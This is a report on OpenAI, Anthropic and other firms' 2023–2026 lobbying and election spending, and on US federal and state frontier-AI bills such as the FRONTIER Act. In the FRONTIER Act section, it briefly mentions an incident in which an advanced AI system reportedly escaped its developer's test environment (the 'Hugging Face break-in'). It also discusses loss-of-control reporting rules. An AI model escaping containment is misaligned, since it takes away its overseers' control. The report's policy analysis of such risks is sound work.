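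## What the companies spent on lobbying and elections, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had barely begun to lobby Washington in 2023. In the first half of 2026, they together reported $5.75 million of federal lobbying, according to totals in Taffe (2026), *AI companies spend record sums on Washington lobbying*. Election spending was far larger. By September 2026, Anthropic had given $40 million to one political group, about five times what it had spent on federal lobbying from 2023 to June 2026.

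### Federal lobbying by company

OpenAI's first reported federal lobbying was in the last quarter of 2023, when it spent $260,000. Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier, lists the company's quarterly totals from then until the end of 2025. Its figures agree with those from more reliable sources. The $890,000 it lists for the last quarter of 2025 matches OpenAI's official filing, and its four quarterly totals for that year add up to the $2.99 million reported in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a bipartisan political reform group.

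Anthropic's 2023 spending is less certain. The Washington Examiner puts it at $210,000, while Techcom's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) puts it at $280,000. Anthropic did not register its own lobbyists until March 2024, so the 2023 money must have gone to outside firms. Both sums are small, and nothing later in this report depends on which is correct.

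The comparison includes the chip designer Nvidia because it fought Anthropic over exports to China. Nvidia returned to lobbying in December 2022 and had spent about $600,000 on it by the end of 2023. The table shows what each company spent after 2023, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| Anthropic | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
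| Nvidia | 0.64 | 4.95 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Microsoft | about 10 | 10.1 | 2.6 | about 3 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | about 15 | 16.62 | 4.13 | 5.3 |
| Meta | about 24 | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |

Most of these figures come from Issue One. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives its second-quarter numbers, and Tech Oversight's *653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026) reproduces Issue One's first-quarter list. Anthropic's totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Techcom and Axios, and its $1.56 million figure comes from the official filing, Anthropic (2026). The rounded figures for 2024 are calculated from the percentage changes that Issue One reported for 2025.

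News reports often give a smaller lobbying figure for Google than Issue One gives for Alphabet. For the second quarter of 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (The Next Web, 2026) reports $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet. Alphabet files through several subsidiaries (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*), so the smaller figure probably covers only one of them. The gap for Microsoft is smaller, at $2.69 million against about $3 million.

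The older companies still spend much more, but their spending has grown slowly. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), almost the same as the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times that in the first quarter of 2026. Nvidia's spending rose nearly eightfold in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists and Meta for 86, according to Issue One. Anthropic's own filing lists seven, not counting people at the firms it hires.

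These totals exclude lobbying in the states, where much of the dispute over safety rules took place. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI was backing the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for disasters. Anthropic was backing another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and set up a system for reporting incidents.

### Why two totals for the same companies differ

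The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies they spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own totals for that quarter, which are the same in Issue One and The Next Web, add up to $4.42 million.

The most likely explanation for the missing $1.7 million is that POGO counted outside lobbying firms' fees twice. The law firm Akin Gump, for example, has its own registration for OpenAI, so adding up every report that names OpenAI would count the firm's fee again.

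POGO's longer-term total is also higher than what the companies reported. POGO put the three companies' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million. Their own reports total about $22.5 million through June 2026, and adding POGO's $7.5 million for the third quarter raises that to only $30 million. Fees to outside firms could account for much of the roughly $7 million difference. According to Ithildin, OpenAI paid three firms $1.94 million through the end of 2025. The Washington Examiner's figures suggest that Anthropic paid its firms about $1.25 million over the same period. Together these fees come to about $3.2 million, not counting Nvidia's firms or any fees paid in 2026.

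Other sources have also made the mistake of adding outside firms' fees to a company's own reported spending. Ithildin does this for OpenAI, adding the fees to the company's $5.01 million to get a "grand total" of $6.95 million. The Washington Examiner gives Anthropic just over $5.1 million up to the end of 2025, which is close to the sum of the company's own reports and its firms' fees. The Examiner's figure for the third quarter of 2025 is $1.18 million, while Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, gives $1.01 million for Anthropic's own filing.

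Late corrections might explain part of POGO's gap, since OpenAI has amended at least two of its earlier reports. To explain all of it, they would have had to raise the three companies' second-quarter total by more than a third. $4.42 million is the better figure for that quarter. If POGO's growth rate is right, the comparable third-quarter figure would be about $5.4 million, not $7.5 million.

Databases can also understate a company's spending. Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC* shows only $240,000 across four filings, apparently because it lists reports from one outside firm, Aquia Group, separately from Anthropic's own.

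### Two filings, line by line

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* for the last quarter of 2025 has three entries. The first, under the computer industry, lists four lobbyists who discussed AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright with both chambers of Congress and the White House. The second, under copyright, lists two of the four, who discussed AI and copyright with Congress only. The third, under science and technology, differs from the first by listing privacy instead of copyright and adding the Commerce and Labor departments.

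During those three months congressional Republicans tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the defence bill, and Trump signed his executive order against those laws. Neither preemption nor safety appears in the filing, but OpenAI may still have lobbied on preemption, because the words "artificial intelligence" would cover it. Its contacts with the White House could equally have been about the executive order or data centres. The subject list also doesn't explain why OpenAI's lobbyists talked to the Labor Department, since nothing on it is about jobs.

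Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter of 2026 is much more detailed, with seven entries. To judge by their titles and the notes beside them, the twelve numbered bills fall into these groups:

- three on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment
- three on AI's effects on jobs and the economy
- two on military uses of AI
- two listed under consumer safety, including a package on children's safety online
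- one on the intelligence agencies
- one on threats to critical infrastructure

None of them is recognisably a bill about testing frontier models, publishing safety plans or overriding state laws. An "AI National Security Safeguards Act", listed without a number, may come closest. Otherwise those subjects would fall under "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards" or "Artificial Intelligence Oversight", neither of which names a bill. The filing is quite specific about chips but vague about the rules that would apply to Anthropic itself. Counting lines wouldn't show the company's priorities, because almost the same long list appears under both the computers and science headings.

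In its first-quarter filing, Anthropic named only three numbered bills and reported contacts with Congress and the White House. In the second quarter it added nine bills and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Commerce oversees the chip exports that Anthropic wanted to restrict. Axios reported that in June the department also imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to its models "going dark" and a scramble to negotiate. The line "Export Controls and Distillation" in the second-quarter filing could therefore cover a request for tougher controls on Nvidia, for relief from the controls on Anthropic, or for both.

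Lobbying filings must also list new lobbyists' recent government jobs. Anthropic added three lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026. One had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate, one had worked at the Defense Department until January 2025, and one had worked for the House Financial Services Committee. The former Defense Department employee would have been useful in a dispute with the Pentagon, though Anthropic also had a lot of ordinary legislation to follow.

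David Sacks accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", but the Washington Examiner reported that the company had also paid nearly $1 million to two firms founded by Republican lobbyists.

### Company money and executives' money in elections

Leading the Future is the largest of the AI industry's super PACs. Bloomberg Government reported that it planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on candidates for Congress who favour lighter regulation. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) describes a second aim, a national framework that would override state laws. The super PAC's main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who supplied what Sludge called "a hefty chunk" of the money.

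| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and others | $125 million planned | Personal, in the Brockmans' case |
| MAGA Inc. | The Brockmans | $25 million | Personal |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $40 million | Company |
| AnthroPAC | Anthropic employees | Up to $5,000 each a year | Personal |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million planned | Company |

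OpenAI spent a fifth as much on federal lobbying from late 2023 to the end of 2025 as the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. alone. The company's filings leave out most of the political money connected with it, though the Brockmans' gifts were personal.

OpenAI is a named sponsor of at least one political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, according to a California filing (OpenAI, 2026). The committee's name suggests that it focuses on child safety rather than catastrophic risk.

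Anthropic funded the other side of the debate over AI regulation. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in late July, according to the New York Post's *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Public First Action had spent little of the money by September. One of its smaller efforts was an advertisement, costing about $100,000, for Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat who had written that government oversight of AI was "essential".

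Meta also used company money. Issue One (2025) reported that Meta had pledged tens of millions of dollars to two new super PACs, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and by February 2026 Sludge put Meta's planned spending at $65 million. Meta has many other interests, including the rules on social media and children, so its super PAC spending is weaker evidence of its views on frontier AI than donations to Leading the Future are of the donors' views.

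By April 2026, technology companies and their leaders had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterms, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). The spending planned by Leading the Future and Meta alone adds up to that amount. Brendan Steinhauser exaggerated when he said that all the money is being used to oppose regulation, since Anthropic's $40 million was not. But Leading the Future alone planned to spend about three times as much as Anthropic.

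### The campaign against Alex Bores

The clearest contest between the two sides was the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, in which Alex Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that by February 2026, opponents funded by AI billionaires had spent $1.1 million on advertisements and messages against him, while Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him. According to Earle, groups connected with Anthropic eventually spent $10 million trying to elect him, including $3 million from Public First Action. He lost to another member of the Assembly, Micah Lasher, who benefited from Leading the Future's attacks on Bores.

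This race is the best evidence that OpenAI's public position differed from its president's political spending. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when the governor signed it in December 2025. Two months later, a super PAC that Brockman helped to fund was trying to keep Bores, the law's author, out of Congress. OpenAI could reply that the law it welcomed was much weaker than the one Bores first wrote, and that the company didn't pay for the attacks. Both points are fair, but legislators deciding whether to write the next safety bill were likely to notice what happened to Bores.

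His defeat doesn't show that spending against AI regulation works, because the groups supporting him also spent heavily and voters had other reasons to choose between two Democratic legislators. The November midterms are even harder to interpret. The Democrats won, but Public First Action's Democratic arm was only part of its operation, and AnthroPAC was set up to give to both parties, so the national result doesn't show whether voters favored either side of the AI debate. Counting winning candidates would also be a poor measure, because super PACs can improve their record by supporting people who would have won anyway.

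### What the spending proves

Lobbying totals show how much companies spent, but not what they lobbied for. POGO's $7.5 million total, for example, combines spending by companies that were lobbying against each other. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, where *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* estimated lost sales at $50 billion, and Anthropic wanted to stop those sales.

The subject of a company's lobbying can be just as ambiguous. In a report on the third quarter of 2026, Gold wrote that AI developers were raising antitrust law in Washington. Rivals that wanted to slow down together for safety might need protection from that law, because agreements between competitors to limit their products are often illegal. A company that feared an investigation or planned to buy a competitor would also have reason to raise it.

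Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in lobbying spending could reflect a campaign for binding rules or an effort to defend itself against the Trump administration. Anthropic spent less than OpenAI in the first quarter of 2025 but had overtaken it by the third, when it reported $1.01 million and OpenAI, according to Legis1, reported $920,000. That was before the Pentagon dispute became a main subject of Anthropic's lobbying, so the dispute doesn't explain how it took the lead. More plausible reasons are its opposition to the moratorium, its support for chip controls, and the ordinary needs of a company that was growing fast and selling to the government.

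Self-protection probably explains more of the growth in 2026. Spending jumped in the first quarter, when Anthropic was lobbying over the Pentagon dispute, and rose another 26% in the quarter when the Commerce Department restricted the company's models. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to want political support in Washington. The Pentagon dispute doesn't fit neatly into either explanation, though, because Anthropic was protecting both its business and a safety policy. According to Axios, the dispute was over the limits Anthropic had set on military use of its models.

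A company that reports spending less may still have as much influence. The Revolving Door Project, which investigates corporate influence on government, reported that OpenAI worked with the White House on an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. The order created a voluntary arrangement for companies to submit models for up to 30 days of cybersecurity checks before release. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sits on the White House's AI advisory council. Access like this may give a company more influence than several lobbyists would, but it adds little or nothing to the company's reported spending.

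Election gifts are better evidence of whether a donor wants more or less AI regulation, because the recipients say what kind of candidate they support. Anthropic paid to help elect candidates who wanted more, and the Brockmans paid to help elect candidates who wanted less. But the gifts don't show whether Anthropic wants regulation in order to hold back its rivals, as James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, claimed to the New York Post: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." That depends on what the rules would require and which companies would have to follow them, and Public First Action's support for "safety rules" is too general to settle it.

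## The federal bills of 2026 and OpenAI's state-by-state strategy

OpenAI had been asking for national rules on frontier AI since 2023. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives published a detailed draft, which OpenAI praised in part but did not endorse. By then the company was campaigning for similar safety laws in several large states, less than two years after telling California that states should leave frontier models to the federal government.

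### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the draft after starting from very different positions. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Trahan had wanted more oversight of AI, and wrote that she became convinced a bill was needed because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes the draft as a trade in which Obernolte accepted real federal rules and Trahan accepted broad preemption.

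They released the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. Much of it dealt with jobs, education and research. The part on frontier models copied some passages of California's SB 53 almost word for word. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework, and Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies it would cover. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

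The draft went well beyond SB 53 on audits. Twice a year, a private auditor would check whether a large developer had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were good enough. Illinois's audit covers only compliance with the law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would license the auditors. Bullock thinks licensing matters because developers choose and pay their auditors, who would otherwise compete to be the least demanding. He also liked the Commerce Department's power to set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

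But he found a gap in enforcement. The draft penalized developers for failing to hire an auditor or hiding records from one, but it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate and the developer did nothing.

In return for these duties, states could not, for three years, enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal transparency and audit rules would also expire after three years.

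It was unclear exactly which state laws the draft would displace. Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The office preferred to say that the safety laws would be "federalized", since state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Bullock thought a court would probably not confine the clause to the frontier safety laws, as some commentators had argued. The clause's exact reach was hard to predict because no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating". He was willing to replace the state safety laws with equivalent federal ones, but concluded that this draft would do more harm than good.

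Preemption also drew most of the political opposition. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake". The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed the draft within hours. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter" and that the leaders of two labour unions gave the bill a "hard no".

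### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much shorter bill that kept only the frontier rules and changed many of them.

| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
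| Audit of compliance | Twice a year | Yearly |
| Audit of whether precautions are adequate | Twice a year | At least twice a year, only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million a day | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
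| Imminent catastrophic risk | Auditor must refer it to the attorney general | Auditor must refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" model development | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No expiry date |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a breach of federal law | No provision |

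The new thresholds would cover well-funded newcomers at a much lower revenue than SB 53 does, but only the largest companies would face the most demanding audit. Because that audit would burden established companies but not their nearest challengers, it would do the opposite of a rule that entrenches incumbents. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models if they became cheap to train.

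The July bill also counts more events as reportable incidents than SB 53 does. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified. One of the sponsors, Erin Houchin, seemed to refer to it when she said that an advanced system had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week" and that such incidents should not stay behind closed doors (Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

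The biggest addition would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Wilfully defying an order could mean ten years in prison.

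This section would also protect developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used its export powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a new model, Fable 5. Bullock writes that this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, and that the company got no due process.

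The July bill narrows the enforcement gap that Bullock found but doesn't close it. An auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and could lose its licence if it passed a developer whose precautions turned out to be inadequate. The developer would have to explain in writing what it was doing about the auditor's recommendations. But unless the danger is imminent, the bill mostly leaves the question of when a developer must follow them to later regulations. The test is also debatable, because a model with enormous expected benefits could pass while carrying a risk that an auditor would reject in a less useful one.

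The new preemption clause is much narrower. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws it targets. States could still pass laws on child safety, how people and companies use AI, and their own purchases of it. California's training-data law would probably survive too, since it isn't about catastrophic risk. But on the subjects it covers, the bill would permanently bar states from setting stricter rules. Massachusetts, for example, could not require the independent evaluations every four months that its Senate was considering.

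ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was milder than its verdict on the draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### Where the companies stood

OpenAI came close to supporting the June draft. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called it "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were "thoughtful and worthy of support", but did not say which ones. He wrote this eight days before the sponsors introduced the July bill, on which OpenAI is not known to have taken a position.

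OpenAI published its own plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), in the same week as the June draft, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders. According to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but its job would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". The federal rules would resemble Illinois's SB 315 and override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

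In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could refuse a licence, and in March 2025 OpenAI proposed testing only for companies that volunteered. The blueprint falls between the two, since the government would have to test a model but could not stop its release.

The FRONTIER Act matches the blueprint on preemption and includes the independent audits and incident reporting that Lehane called for in July. It gives the main powers to a new under secretary of commerce, whereas OpenAI wanted CAISI to lead. It also lacks the whistleblower protection that Lehane had listed among the requirements for companies. The most important difference is that the act would let an official halt a model by emergency order. OpenAI has not said whether it would accept this power. It could do so without contradicting itself, because a power to stop a model in an emergency is much weaker than a power to approve every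 release.

Google, Meta and Microsoft are not known to have taken a public position on either version. A year earlier, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for all three were pressing for the moratorium, which offered preemption without imposing any requirements on developers. Their silence on the later bill doesn't show whether they considered its audits and fines too much to accept in return for preemption.

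The trade association NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, generally supported the June effort. But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that he said could expose trade secrets. Although his statement is weak evidence of what any one member wanted, softening the audits as he asked while keeping the preemption clause would have moved the draft much closer to deregulation.

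### What Lehane means by "reverse federalism"

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI had started working through the states. *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) quotes Lehane describing the plan: "use a bunch of the big states to come together and mirror each other". If enough large states passed nearly the same law, developers would in effect have a national standard without an act of Congress. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" and counts California and New York as successes, with Illinois next.

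In his July post, he said the matching laws should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned states against "policy creep" beyond these elements and said they should not carry out highly technical reviews or manage major national security risks.

The strategy was a big change from OpenAI's earlier position. In 2024 Jason Kwon objected to California regulating frontier models at all. In March 2025 Lehane told the White House that "overly burdensome state laws" on American companies could benefit China, as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later he praised three state laws as the foundation of a national standard.

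Lehane says a federal law would still be best, but "in the absence of one, states can move us there". He also argues that Congress will find it easier to pass a national law if large states have already agreed on its contents. This is a sensible response to a deadlock, and the two positions both aim to avoid a patchwork of state laws. But OpenAI had also lost the fight to keep states out, since California and New York had passed their laws and two attempts at preemption in Congress had failed. A company in that position would want the remaining states to copy the laws it could accept, whatever it thought about safety.

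Matching state laws still let any state go further, which a federal ceiling would prevent. The plan works only if states choose not to pass stricter laws, and OpenAI has disagreed with Anthropic over the stricter bill in Massachusetts. The Revolving Door Project says OpenAI's input helped weaken the bills in California and New York. The public record links OpenAI to one modest clause of SB 53, but not to the larger cuts in either state.

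OpenAI then departed from its own list. After the Hugging Face break-in, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and by September it was backing several California bills, including AB 1864, on AI-assisted biological threats, according to Forkast. These requests would put California ahead of New York and Illinois, at least until those states caught up, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to hold every state to a minimal standard. Embarrassment over the break-in probably explains part of the change. Forkast reports that OpenAI was also calling on Congress to pass mandatory federal rules.

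### Brockman's super PAC and the same goal

While OpenAI courted state legislators, Greg Brockman was helping to fund Leading the Future, which wants federal law to override state laws. Stan thinks these positions are consistent when considered alongside OpenAI's request for federal rules, because "who holds the pen" stays the same wherever the rules come from.

OpenAI's blueprint asks Congress to build on the state laws and then preempt them, so the company and the super PAC Leading the Future both want federal preemption. They may disagree about what the federal law should contain. OpenAI says it wants compulsory testing and audits, whereas Leading the Future supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. A candidate could satisfy the super PAC by voting for a law that preempts state rules but requires very little of AI companies.

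The two efforts conflict on one point. Lehane's plan depends on state legislators writing safety bills, but Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, who wrote one of the three laws that Lehane now recommends as a model. Lehane does not mention the super PAC in his post.

### The stalled talks in the Senate

The Senate was negotiating separately. The news outlet Punchbowl reported that the Republican leader John Thune, the Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. According to Newsquawk's summary of the report, Punchbowl's sources said Anthropic wanted the bill to make companies disclose the risks of their systems publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power".

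An injunction is an order to do something or stop doing it, so such a power might have let the department restrict a model for as long as it liked. An order with no time limit and no hearing would be very different from the 90-day orders in the FRONTIER Act, and the summary does not specify which kind the senators had in mind.

Anthropic's reported demand for public disclosure supported a constraining rule, though a light one for Anthropic, which already publishes much of this information. Its other reported demand, removing the injunction power, would have eliminated what was probably the strongest constraint in the bill. Both fit what the company told California in 2024, when it wanted the state to enforce honesty about safety plans but feared that officials would misuse orders issued before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had a newer reason for distrust after the Commerce Department forced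 Fable 5 off the market in June. That makes its objection to the injunction power easier to understand, but it was still asking for the government to have less power over its models.

The account comes from unnamed people, and Anthropic is not known to have given its own. The draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn is better evidence of what it wanted.

The senators' public statements point to a different obstacle, disagreement between the parties. On 9 September Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, voiced concerns on X about the talks. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the dispute as one over how far the legislation should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz, who did not blame any company, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that "we don't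 yet have bipartisan agreement", so the committee could not vote on a bill until after the November election.

Anthropic may well have caused a delay too, but Newsquawk's summary is undated, so it doesn't show whether that dispute came before or after the September standstill. The negotiators' mid-September draft did include a power to block unsafe models, a legal duty of care for AI companies and an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters story. In October Cantwell published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

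### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

With no federal law expected soon, the companies made promises instead. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September, after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI pledged to do so and paused training its most capable models. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

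On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and revise the limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) than surrender human control.

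OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about ten, and lower is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and doesn't require choosing a set of exam questions. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could also get round the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks and can make it far more capable without improving its predictions of text.

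Such a limit would constrain OpenAI more than a transparency law does. It would bind whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up, so it isn't an obvious way to protect a leader. A company that was behind would have a commercial reason to propose it, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were close enough that either might have gained from it. The cost of proving that safeguards were adequate could also keep smaller developers below the limit for longer.

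OpenAI is not known to have supported any bill that would make such limits binding. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop a model, but only when a catastrophe is imminent, and OpenAI has not publicly backed them. Another House bill from July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That requirement would not limit how capable the systems can become. The California measures that OpenAI supported concern security, monitoring and biological threats. To enforce a binding limit, someone would need the authority to refuse a model that exceeded it, and OpenAI said in its June blueprint that CAISI should not have that authority.

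## Anthropic's draft federal bill and the dispute over its record, June to December 2026

In early June 2026 OpenAI proposed that federal testers should recommend safeguards for powerful models but have no power to block them. A week later Anthropic proposed giving the government the power to block them, and asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passed a rigorous federal law. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was weaker than Anthropic's public proposal on several points. One of its angriest critics worked for a group that had sided with Anthropic on SB 53.

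### What Anthropic proposed in June

Anthropic released its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had so far asked mainly for measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls. He admitted these were not enough but said they had felt like all that was possible.

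In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed to cover any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, and the spending test would catch rich start-ups with little revenue, which escape that law's main duties. Each covered developer would have to:

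- test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse
- publish a safety framework, certify every year that it had followed it, and publish a risk report at least every six months
- give an independent evaluator its unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and let the evaluator publish its own view of the danger
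- guard its models against theft and regularly test its own defences
- report serious incidents, including any theft of a model's weights, within 15 days
- let employees and contractors raise concerns anonymously, and not retaliate against them

In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to leave contractors out of SB 1047's whistleblower protection, so the framework's protection for contractors was a change of position. Fines under the framework would grow with a company's worldwide revenue, unlike SB 53's flat maximum of $1 million. But the framework kept SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable loss of control. A month later, the Hugging Face break-in exposed the gap in that definition.

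Anthropic was less definite about how to stop a dangerous model and offered lawmakers several options. An agency could act if a developer had skipped an evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to ask a court for these remedies, with temporary orders in emergencies. Congress could also forbid the agency to act on its own opinion of the risk.

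The section on preemption was much firmer. Congress should not override state law unless the federal law "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, the federal law should displace only state rules on the functions it takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and courts should resolve any doubt in the states' favour. Obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported the company's appeal to Congress in similar terms.

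Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that the government's power to block models should go beyond existing law and the proposals then in Congress. That was a demanding request in June, because the House discussion draft gave no official the power to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act added such a power in July, so by the autumn Anthropic's request no longer went beyond the proposals in Congress.

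The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, which came two days after the framework, also covered Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Critics later blamed the leaked bill's caution on the order. The order may well have had an effect, but Anthropic had listed court approval as an option before the department acted.

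### What the leaked bill contained

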